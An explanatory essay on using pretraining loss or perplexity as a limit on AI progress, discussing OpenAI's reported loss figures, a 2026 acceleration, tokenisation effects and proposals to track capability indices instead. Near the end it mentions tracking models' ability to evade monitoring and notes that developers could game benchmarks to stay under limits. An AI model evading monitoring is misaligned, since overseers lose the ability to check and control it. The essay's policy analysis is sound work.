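perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. At each step, the later model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

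Loss doesn't reach a ceiling the way a percentage score does, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The choice of text may not matter much, since Ivanov got similar results for open models with perplexity calculated on code, web text or mixed training data.

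Loss can also show changes in the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cautions that these figures come from a small amount of unseen text, as OpenAI acknowledges, but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

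However, Kaplan's reply of December 4, which oaoage summarises, lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through the training setup or the evaluation format, and capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

GPT-4.5 and o3 show how serious the first drawback is. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose loss is about 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, at about 0.902. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart, so such a limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them.

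Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if results from open models also apply to the leading closed ones. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap leaves later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, but a government or company that relied on perplexity alone would miss the remaining progress.

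Comparing companies is even harder because each measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage's summary, this means only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the values. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a text equally well overall but one uses 20% fewer tokens, that model's loss per token is 25% higher, or 0.95 instead of 0.76. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still be using different code.

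Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that the reply raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which OpenAI's two essays do not mention.

Replacing perplexity with a general capability index would count the gains from reinforcement learning, but developers could still manipulate the index. Epoch AI warns that they can inflate a model's value by training for particular benchmarks. Under a limit, they would benefit from a lower value, and could get one by postponing training in the answer formats that the benchmarks require. A model could also stay under a general limit while being unusually good at one dangerous skill, just as model B's strength in computer use does not show in its general score. Separate limits for separate capabilities would catch such a model,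 as long as someone other than its developer runs the tests.
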